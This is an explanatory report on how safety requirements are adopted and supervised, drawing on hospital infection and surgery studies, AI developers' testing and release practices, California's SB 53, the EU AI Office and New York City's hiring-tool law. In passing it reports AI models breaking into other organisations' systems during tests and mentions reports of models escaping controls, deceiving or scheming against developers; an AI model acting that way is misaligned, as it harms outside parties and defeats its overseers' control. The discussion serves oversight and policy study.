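A Michigan programme aimed to prevent infections in intensive care patients from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. It promoted five practices, including hand-washing, covering the patient with full sterile drapes and removing lines that the patient no longer needed. The programme used a checklist, which is an added step, and a dedicated cart for the procedure, which works more like a changed default because the right equipment is already at hand.

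According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, 103 intensive-care units with 85% of the state's intensive-care beds completed the programme. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use. The original study had no control group, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

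England copied the programme in 2009 under the name Matching Michigan and enrolled more than 200 units in stages. By the end, the infection rate was 1.48 per 1,000 days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. But units still waiting to join had been improving just as fast as those already taking part, so it was unclear how much the programme had contributed.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 units and interviewed 98 staff. Seventeen of the units were in the programme. Staff in one of these said the programme had transformed their care, and staff in five others said it had reinforced improvements already under way. The other 11 had changed little because of it, apart from setting up a system to collect infection data.

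Most units already followed the recommended practices fairly well, including the two outside the programme. But staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the line, rather than fill it in afterwards as an audit, and only two units consistently used it that way. A hospital counting completed forms could have missed this problem.

Senior doctors made much of the difference. One junior doctor described inserting lines with "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant in charge did it that way and would allow nothing else. In the transformed unit, a senior nurse watched each insertion and was explicitly encouraged to interrupt if something went wrong. The consultants let the nurse observe them too, so that junior staff could see that the same rules applied to everyone. With the nurse enforcing it, the form became close to a requirement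 for going ahead with an insertion.

Data helped only where staff believed it. The transformed unit had assumed its infection rate was acceptable, and staff were shocked into acting when they learned it wasn't. Some other units dismissed high rates as bad data, while others took low rates as proof that they didn't need to change, even where their counting was unreliable. One senior nurse said that when hospital executives emailed to ask why a unit had not submitted its numbers, staff went back to ticking boxes.

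English units had also been through many government infection campaigns, and many regarded this one as another order from above about a problem they had already solved. A government agency ran the English programme, whereas a university and the state's hospital association had led Michigan's. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think Michigan's regular meetings built a community in which units held one another to a standard. English teams attended two training events and then had little contact. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody observed the Michigan units in the same way during their programme. One of the study's four authors had also been clinical lead of the English programme.

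For the weapons test, the English experience suggests first finding out what the evaluators already do. If they have been running a good test for a year, a new form will look like an insult, and the owner might do better to make sure the results reach the release review.

### Trying the change and training the team

In *Disrupted Routines*, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001) studied a harder kind of change, in which people had to work together differently. Sixteen hospitals were learning a new heart operation. The surgeon worked through a small cut between the ribs instead of opening the chest, and a balloon inside the main artery replaced the usual clamp. Surgeons could not see or feel the balloon, so they depended on colleagues to read the monitors and speak up.

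The researchers conducted 165 interviews and used clinical data on all 669 operations the hospitals performed in their first six months. They compared the seven hospitals that adopted the operation most successfully with the seven that did worst. The surgeon actively coached the team at all seven successful hospitals, but at only one of the others. Staff felt safe raising concerns at all seven successful hospitals and at two of the others. Size, resources, academic status and support from senior management were not associated with success.

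*Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) describes four of the hospitals in detail under invented names. Of these, Chelsea and Mountain differ most. At Chelsea, a famous surgeon who had already done 60 of the operations elsewhere skipped the team's practice run because he thought the technique was not especially difficult. The hospital eventually stopped doing the operation. At Mountain, a junior surgeon rehearsed with the full team and discussed how they would need to communicate. The same people did the first 15 cases, six of them in the first week, and the hospital became one of the most successful users of the technique.

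This evidence is only suggestive. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and Edmondson and colleagues called their ideas speculative. Staff may also have described their surgeon more generously if the operation was going well at their hospital. Keeping a team together seemed to help at Mountain but did not explain success across the 16 hospitals.

Still, a new safety review may take much more practice than its planners expect. The company that made the equipment expected teams to need about eight operations before they could work at normal speed, but most needed 30 to 40. A developer that releases a model every six weeks would take about four years to reach 35 releases, so its staff cannot get enough practice from real launches and will have to rehearse the review.

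The easiest way to rehearse a new procedure is to apply it to a past release. The owner takes the timetable of the last launch and asks the team to carry out the procedure as if it had applied then. This quickly reveals practical problems, such as evaluators who had no access to the final version or a reviewer who was on holiday and had no deputy. The team can next try the procedure on a minor update and then on a major release, with someone noting every point where people had to improvise.

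Training should include whoever can overrule the others, since the surgeon at Chelsea was the one who skipped practice. It should also rehearse a bad result, because the requirement exists for that case. For example, the head of evaluation could report, three days before an announced launch, that the model has crossed the threshold, and the launch manager would have to respond.

### A rule for exceptions

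Some exceptions to a testing requirement are reasonable. If a security flaw in a released model exposes customers, the developer may need to release a fix the same day, before it could repeat a four-week test. Without a rule for these cases, staff will either leave customers exposed or find an informal way around the requirement, which they may then use again for less urgent reasons.

A workable rule could have five parts:

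- Someone who does not answer for the launch date grants the exception.
- The exception covers one check on one version of the model.
- The person granting it writes down the reason beforehand.
- It expires on a fixed date, by which time the team must have finished the test. For a four-week test, that could be 30 days later.
- The owner reports the number of exceptions to senior management every quarter.

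Counting exceptions is useful because frequent exceptions usually mean the procedure does not fit the work. If three of the last six releases needed an exception, the owner should change the schedule or the test.

An internal exception does not release a large developer from its published framework, no matter who approved the exception. The developer should therefore write any exceptions it expects to need into the framework.

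Companies disagree with their critics about whether leaders should be able to overrule safety staff. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks under its Preparedness Framework. The argument for removing this power is that the leaders who hold it also feel the most pressure to launch. The argument for keeping it is that leaders answer for the company's decisions, and a committee can wrongly block a launch or wrongly approve one. A company that keeps the override could at least require its leaders to give the board written reasons before the launch, so that they have to defend the decision to people who did not make it.

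### Evaluation and release at AI developers

Developers' published documents describe many of the right routines. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched more than a dozen companies' safety frameworks and model reports for text matching the safety measures in a draft of the EU Code. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. These passages do not show how often staff follow the routines when a release is late.

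The *AI Safety Index* examines practice more directly, because its risk assessment section grades the tests companies have run rather than their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four companies failed. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with broad evaluations and varied outside testing, and Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research or scheme against their developers.

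The link between test results and release decisions looks weaker than the tests themselves. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI therefore appears to have added a step with no required follow-up. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

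These judgements depend heavily on what companies disclose. The panel used public material and a survey, which xAI did not return, so xAI could have an undisclosed procedure. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face or any changes the companies made afterwards.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. It also reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it launched.

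The reply about automation is reasonable for tests that ask a model a fixed set of questions, since software can run thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing for work that depends on people, such as an outside expert learning to get the most out of an unfamiliar system. The second reply can only be judged by comparing the two versions, a weakness it shares with Google's first defence of its Deep Think update.

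In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare the AI industry with organisations that suffered famous disasters, and list permanent rush among the shared warning signs. One of their cases resembles the argument about earlier versions. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues argue from analogy and do not measure how common such reasoning is at AI companies. They also suspect that many AI audits and documents are rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. If so, there would be a means–ends gap even when staff complete every one.

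### A release that overruns by a week

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model six weeks after finishing its training. Evaluation takes four weeks, and building and checking safeguards against whatever the evaluators find takes another three, so the work would finish a week after the planned launch.

The simplest option is to launch a week late, which lets the company keep all its promises and test the model it will release. If every launch is a week late, and work on each release starts only after the last one has launched, the company will release about 7.4 models a year instead of 8.7. It may also lose customers to a competitor that launches first. Together these losses may add up to a lot of money, but managers can at least see them and argue about them.

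Alternatively, the evaluators could start a week before training ends, on a nearly finished version, so that everything fits into six weeks. But the last week of training may change what the model can do, and the results would then describe a model that nobody will use. The developer can reduce this risk by repeating the quickest tests on the finished model while other staff work on safeguards. It needs to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For instance, if the early version scored 30% on the weapons test, the rule might require a full new evaluation if the finished model scores above 35%. A score of 42% would then delay the launch. Without such a rule, the launch manager would have to decide, a week before launch, whether 42% is close enough to 30%. The developer must also state in its public report which version it tested, or the report could mislead readers.

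The third option is to cut a week of tests, and the effect depends on which tests are cut. Dropping one of two tests that measure nearly the same thing may lose very little information. Reducing the number of attempts can weaken the evaluation more than it seems to. If the model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that evaluators never see it succeed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, in the 100 attempts they had planned. With 75 attempts, the chance is 0.98⁷⁵, or about 22%. Cutting a quarter of the attempts therefore raises the chance of missing the danger by about two thirds, though the published result would be no successes in either case.

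The developer should accept the delay for this release. For the next one, it could reasonably test an earlier version, once the team has agreed on the rule for retesting and tried it on an old model. Cutting a test makes sense only if the evaluators themselves can show that it adds nothing and the framework does not promise it.

If the same overrun happens at every release, the schedule is at fault. The developer could have its planning system set each launch date seven weeks after training ends by default, and require anyone who wants an earlier date to request an exception.

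## Preparing a regulator for a new duty

An incident report that a developer files on time is of little use unless someone at the regulator can receive, understand and act on it. Public bodies go through much the same stages of adoption as companies, usually with less money and a start date that legislators set before anyone had hired staff for the work.

### What has to exist before the first report arrives

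A public body needs six things before it can apply a new rule, roughly in this order:

1. A mandate, meaning a law that sets out what the body may demand from firms and what it may do with the answers.
2. A responsible unit, with a head and a budget of its own.
3. Staff who understand the technology. A general emergency planner can't judge, for instance, whether a model's deception points to a greater catastrophic risk.
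4. A secure channel for reports, since a description of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape.
5. Guidance for firms on the points that the law leaves open, such as when a company has "discovered" an incident.
6. Internal procedures that settle who opens a report, how soon, and whom they call.

Hiring experts, the third step, tends to delay the others. A contractor can build a web form in weeks, but only experts can write useful guidance or decide which reports are urgent, and an agency can't hire them until it has the money. If the agency has no power to make rules, firms may ignore its advice, however many experts it hires.

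### California's first year

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given California a dedicated regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, to issue guidance, update the law's scope by regulation and set auditing standards. SB 53 divides a smaller set of tasks among existing bodies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Cal OES, the state's emergency office, reviews incident reports. The Attorney General enforces the Act and hears from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology advises legislators each year on which developers the law should cover.

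This arrangement saved the state from building a new agency, but it left nobody with a general power to say what the duties mean. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead. The only rule-making power the committee lists for Cal OES is to designate federal laws or guidance documents that meet certain conditions. Cal OES could presumably still publish its view of when the 15 days for reporting an incident begin, but a developer could dispute it.

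Cal OES also had little warning. In July 2025 the bill still assigned incident reports to the Attorney General. The 5 September version assigned them to Cal OES instead, and developers' duties began on 1 January 2026. Because the change came late, the estimate of the bill's costs left out Cal OES, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

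The official reporting system was not ready on the day companies had to start reporting. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, written for companies' general counsel, told readers that Cal OES had yet to release the system and that they should use the contact details on the Cal OES website until then. By May, Cal OES was running a secure portal through its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES does not seem to have missed a legal deadline. The Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, says that the office "shall establish" a reporting mechanism, and the Assembly committee's analysis gives no date for this, although it gives a date for each of the annual reports the state must write.

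Interim contact details are reasonable for a rare kind of report. They are less suitable for large developers' quarterly summaries of internal risk, because the Act requires Cal OES to protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

In his budget for the 2026–27 fiscal year, which began on 1 July 2026, Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up and run the SB 53 reporting channels. He also proposed eight positions for the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. In March, the committee's staff recommended holding both requests open, which postponed the decision. Even if legislators later approved them in full, the money would arrive six months after the duty began.

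Two positions is a small number for an office with 1,914. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. Two capable people could probably read everything that arrives under the present law. If eight large developers each filed a summary every quarter, the office would receive 32 a year, plus a few incident reports. But the two would also have to run the portal, answer developers' questions and prepare the annual report on incidents, and nobody could cover for them if both were away.

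Cal OES's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, along with the Attorney General's on whistleblowers and the Department of Technology's on the law's scope. The Department of Technology had begun consulting by September 2026, when Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations for its workshops. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for what companies must report. A nearly empty report from Cal OES could therefore mean that few incidents occurred or that the law's definition misses most of them.

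### A larger job before the first one has settled

In September 2026, Newsom gave Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency about two months to recommend stronger rules. In November, they recommended baseline standards and independent testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents, and to do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or lacked expertise. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and, according to Random Lengths News, cap the use of AI to design new AI.

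All of these powers would require technical staff, and some would require them outside office hours. If a developer discovers an incident at six on Wednesday evening and uses the full 48 hours the state allows for reporting it, the report arrives at six on Friday evening. Cal OES staff who work only office hours would not open it until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, which is longer than the company had to investigate the incident and write the report. A shutdown power would need round-the-clock staffing even more, along with someone senior enough to order a shutdown and an engineer who can tell whether the company has complied.

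California has taken the steps in a more sensible order with auditors, passing two laws that set up registration and credentials before any developer has to hire one. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029 under the law as passed, but Mondaq reports that Newsom's order moved some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. If legislators later require audits, the state should already know who is qualified to do them.

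In a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, Singer and colleagues argue that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risk for years. The choices they single out are which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information by urgency. They also want the state to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Cal OES has since gained some of that expertise by hiring Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report.

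The idea that early choices last came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on which legislators based SB 53. The report drew the idea partly by analogy from the early governance of the internet. SB 53's own history is some evidence against it, since the state was proposing to replace the law's main reporting deadline within a year of the law taking effect. But some choices, such as how to define an incident, are harder to reverse than a deadline. Once companies have built their reporting systems around one definition and officials have a year of data that uses it, both have a reason to keep it even if it works badly.

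Bommasani and colleagues also suggested checking which existing regulators could act on reports of harm before creating new powers. That advice applies well to Cal OES, which can pass an incident report to others but has no power under SB 53 to penalise the company that filed it.

### The European Union's longer run-up

The European Commission set up its AI Office early in 2024, about eighteen months before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. In May 2024 it said it planned for the office to employ more than 140 people. Only two of the office's five original units were supervisory, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The other three worked on research, innovation and the social uses of AI. The number of people in the two supervisory units is therefore a better measure than the total of whether the office can supervise a company like OpenAI.

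The guidance came late, although the office had been set up early. The AI Act called for the Code of Practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. A developer that waited for the final wording had 23 days to read the Code, decide whether to sign it and change its procedures before the duties began. The Commission's guidelines on which companies and models the duties cover followed on 18 July. The large companies had seen several drafts of the Code, so the delay probably hurt smaller providers more.

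The Act softened the effect by delaying the Commission's enforcement powers by a year. During that year, the AI Office could talk to companies and learn from what they sent, but could not fine them. A company could therefore neglect its duties at little risk, but the office had time to find out which parts of the Code companies interpreted differently before it had to penalise anyone over them.

National authorities supervise most of the rest of the Act, including the rules for AI in products and in sensitive uses such as hiring. Each member state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the date. Germany, for example, planned to give the main role to its telecoms and energy regulator but had not yet passed the law to do so. The Act requires these authorities to have permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, but a state that has not chosen an authority is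 unlikely to have started recruiting them. Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff.

| Body | Announced role | In place when the duty began | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receive and review incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Interim contact details | Secure portal by May 2026; two positions and $618,000 a year proposed from July 2026 |
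| California Attorney General | Enforce SB 53; receive whistleblowers' reports | An existing legal department and whistleblower hotline | Eight positions and $2.2 million proposed from July 2026; sued OpenAI in November under other laws |
| EU AI Office | Supervise providers of general-purpose models | A working office; Code and guidelines a few weeks old; no power to fine | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
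| EU national authorities | Supervise most other parts of the AI Act | Many states had not designated one | Some states made their designations after the deadline |

The Attorney General was the best prepared on the first day, because legal departments routinely enforce new statutes. Cal OES and the AI Office, which had to do unfamiliar work, were still preparing when their duties began.

### How US agencies carried out earlier AI orders

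Public bodies have trouble meeting new AI duties even when they only have to write something down. For Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that the federal government had met each requirement in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders, all of which had the force of law. They searched more than 200 federal agencies for evidence on two of the central requirements, which were to publish plans identifying the agencies' powers to regulate AI and to publish an inventory of their own uses of it.

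Lawrence, Cui and Ho could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of all the requirements. Of the agencies they examined for regulatory plans, 88% had not provided one, and roughly half or more of agencies had not filed an inventory. The researchers blamed a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity, both in the agencies and at national level.

The method can't distinguish tasks that were never done from tasks that an agency did but didn't publish, so the true completion rate may be higher. This matters less for the plans and inventories, because agencies were required to publish them. A small agency with no power over AI might also reasonably have thought it had nothing to plan, though it could have published a short statement saying so. The 88% is still a poor result, because the requirement mainly involved agencies reading their own statutes.

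A later audit found that filing had improved more than the quality of the inventories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 on 23 of the largest agencies. Twenty had listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five had given complete information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Their sample left out the small agencies that Stanford had searched, so comparing the two sets of figures would exaggerate the progress. Still, agencies had learned to produce inventories before they could rely on the contents, much like the English intensive-care units that set up a system to collect infection data and changed little else.

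None of these duties involved judging a powerful company's safety claims under time pressure. If agencies struggled to list their own software, a legislature should not assume that passing a law is enough to get a new supervisory duty carried out.

### Trying out a new way of inspecting nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced its method of supervising nuclear plants in 2000, after trying the new method at a few of them. Under the old system, officials graded each plant every year or two on broad areas such as operations and maintenance, and senior managers placed the worst plants on a watch list. Plant owners and members of Congress complained that the grades were subjective and slow to reflect conditions at the plants.

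Under the replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, each plant reports figures every quarter, such as how often its reactor has shut down unexpectedly. Inspectors carry out the same basic inspections at every plant and rate each problem by how much it adds to the risk of an accident, from green for very low through white and yellow to red. A published table then sets the NRC's response. A plant with all its results in green gets only the basic inspections, and worse results bring more inspections, meetings with senior officials and eventually an order to shut down.

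The NRC tested the process at nine sites for six months from the end of May 1999 and extended it to almost all plants in April 2000. It treated the following year as a further trial and reviewed the results. The trials exposed problems that were hard to see in the written plan. For instance, the process counted manual emergency shutdowns against a plant, and critics worried that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should.

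Before the change, an experienced inspector could record many small faults and argue that together they showed a badly run plant. Under the new system, inspectors had to estimate the risk from each fault using a standard method and leave minor ones to the plant's own repair programme. Many disliked this, and in January 2000, three months before the full launch, Congress's auditors reported from a survey that NRC staff had not fully accepted the changes. Some feared that the new method would fail to identify a plant in slow decline.

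They had a point. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant's reported numbers had been green. The staged changeover had helped the NRC put its new process into practice, but it could not guarantee that the process measured the right things.

AI supervisors start from a weaker position than the NRC, which had decades of operating records, about a hundred similar reactors and its own inspectors stationed at every plant. SB 53 provides for no inspectors. But a supervisor could easily copy the pilot. Cal OES could ask three developers to file reports of invented incidents through its portal, time how long staff took to recognise the urgent one, and compare how the companies interpreted the same facts.

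Cal OES's work on California's emergency phone system shows the risk of testing late. The agency is moving the system to a digital network, and by late 2024 it had begun switching voice calls at 23 of the state's roughly 450 dispatch centres. It paused the project after reports of lost and misrouted calls. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee puts spending since 2019 at $456.6 million and expects completion in 2030 instead of 2022. Committee staff also found that earlier updates from Cal OES had left out or understated serious problems. Starting with 23 centres limited the damage, because the rest had not yet switched their calls. But Cal OES had already connected every centre to a regional design that it now considers unworkable, so the trial came too late to save much of the money. A reporting portal is far simpler than a phone network, so these problems are weak evidence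 about whether the portal works. But they suggest that legislators should ask for test results as well as progress reports.

### Matching the start date to the budget

Much of the delay in California came from the timing of laws and budgets. A bill that the governor signs in September usually takes effect on 1 January, but new funding usually doesn't arrive until 1 July. Unless the bill provides its own funding, the responsible body has to begin the work with its existing staff.

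Suppose California passes the 48-hour reporting rule in September 2027. If the rule applies from January 2028, Cal OES has less than four months to prepare and no new staff. If it applies from January 2029, Cal OES can hire over the summer of 2028, publish draft guidance in October, run a trial with a few developers in November and fix the portal in December. With the later date, however, the state might not hear about a serious incident in 2028 until two weeks after a company discovers it.

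The legislature could avoid most of this cost by introducing the duty in two stages. From January 2028, developers would have to report the wider range of incidents within the existing 15 days and keep a log of when they discovered each one. The 48-hour deadline would follow a year later, once Cal OES had people on call to read the reports. By then, the logs would also show how quickly companies could have reported, which would help officials judge whether 48 hours was realistic.

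## Supervising in practice

Officials who supervise compliance with a new rule rarely have time to apply all of it. They have to choose which reports to read closely, which companies to question and which apparent breaches to let go, and the law usually gives them little guidance. Those choices largely determine how the rule affects a company.

### Two views of discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky made the classic argument about such choices in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with the public. They have more work than they can do, their goals conflict, and their managers can't watch them closely. So they ration their time by making people wait, giving standard answers, or favouring the cases most likely to turn out well. Lipsky argued that these habits add up to the policy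 the public gets, whatever the legislature intended.

An official who handles AI incident reports could easily end up in the same position. Suppose twenty reports arrive in a month and she has time to investigate three. If she always picks the ones that mention an injury, companies will eventually learn that she doesn't ask about the others and will put less work into those reports, even though nobody decided that incidents without injuries are unimportant.

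Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey were more hopeful in *Governing the Gap* (2011). They studied a research university that was building a system to make its laboratories comply with environmental, health and safety rules. General rules never fit a particular laboratory perfectly, and some of the staff responsible for safety accepted this as a normal part of their job. They asked scientists and technicians how the work was really done, arranged small practical fixes, and kept adjusting them. Practice never matched the rules exactly, but it stayed tolerably close. Huising and Silbey called this relational regulation.

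Suppose a laboratory keeps its waste solvent under a bench because the approved cabinet is at the far end of the corridor. An inspector could record the same violation every month. A safety coordinator who knows the laboratory might instead move a small cabinet into the room and return two weeks later to see whether anyone is using it.

Lipsky thought that discretion under pressure tends to pull a policy away from its purpose, although he also thought the work was impossible without it. In Huising and Silbey's account, discretion keeps practice close to the rule. Much of the difference probably comes from working conditions. Lipsky's officials processed a stream of people they hardly knew, while the laboratory staff dealt repeatedly with the same people and could find out whether a fix had lasted. The laboratory staff also worked for the university they were regulating, so they are more like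 the owner of a requirement at an AI developer than a government official. Huising and Silbey studied a single university, and their study explains how staff kept practice close to the rules but does not establish that there were fewer accidents.

Supervisors of frontier AI oversee few companies, so they could get to know each one, as the laboratory staff did. But an official who depends on a company's goodwill for information may hesitate to penalise it.

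### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers much simpler software than frontier models, but it has been in force long enough for outsiders to study how the city supervises compliance. The city passed the law in late 2021, postponed it twice and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers that use "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications, to help decide whom to hire or promote.

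An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by race and gender, post the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.7, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, which can create a means–ends gap.

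In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had posted the required documents. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They then verified the results and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

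Wright and colleagues were careful not to call these numbers mass disobedience. An employer with no notice on its website might not use a hiring tool at all, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might have sent the notice by email, which the law allows, or put it somewhere the students didn't look. Or it might have been breaking the law, perhaps because it had never heard of it, had not yet found an auditor, or did not want to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an observer can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

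The main cause is the definition of a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a written test 30% each. If the employer changes all three weights to one third, the law no longer applies, although the software and the applicants are the same. Only someone inside the company can see the weights. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

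Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. Publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day. Of the 386 ratios in published reports, Wright and colleagues found only nine below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make the tools look better than they are overall, though Wright and colleagues could not prove this.

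More reports appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 audit reports, covering 116 audits, that were public by early November 2024. They searched for every public report, so their total can't be compared with a count from 391 employers.

### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. Relying on complaints is a common way to ration officials' time, and it works reasonably well when victims know something has gone wrong, as tenants without heating do. But an applicant rejected by software usually doesn't know the software exists, particularly if the employer has broken the law by not mentioning it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department by the time they published.

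In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent intake and incomplete documentation of complaints among the findings. According to the Comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

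The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both the department and the Comptroller's auditors reviewed. The department found one problem, while the auditors later found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the same comparison and counts 13 recommendations in the audit. One company could account for several instances, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. The instances are also only potential breaches, because the auditors had the same difficulty determining which tools the law covers. Even so, the gap is too large to blame on the law's wording alone, and the department could have found more by reviewing the same companies more carefully.

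The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department's low count is a warning to AI supervisors about how they interpret their own counts. A supervisor that receives no complaints and finds one problem in 32 companies could easily report that the rule is working. Someone else has to repeat some of the reviews to find out whether it is.

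### The EU's first requests for information

The European Commission started with an advantage over New York's officials because two companies had already told it about their incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed it before the incidents became public. The official left open whether a more formal step would follow.

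The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August, within a month of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One dealt with safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The AI Office sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content, and also asked them how they complied with copyright law.

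News reports have tended to merge the Commission's requests about safety with its requests about training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. According to Mondaq's more detailed account, that number refers to companies asked about training content, and the number asked about safety is not public. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission wanted information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic.

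The Commission can request information without having found a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The fine for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

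The 30 companies the AI Office chose had published no summary and had stayed out of its informal talks about compliance. Companies willing to talk apparently got more time, while those that ignored the office received a legal demand. This resembles relational regulation, with formal powers in reserve for companies that won't take part. It is a sensible use of scarce time if the talks lead to changes. If they don't, a company could avoid a formal request for a long time by attending meetings.

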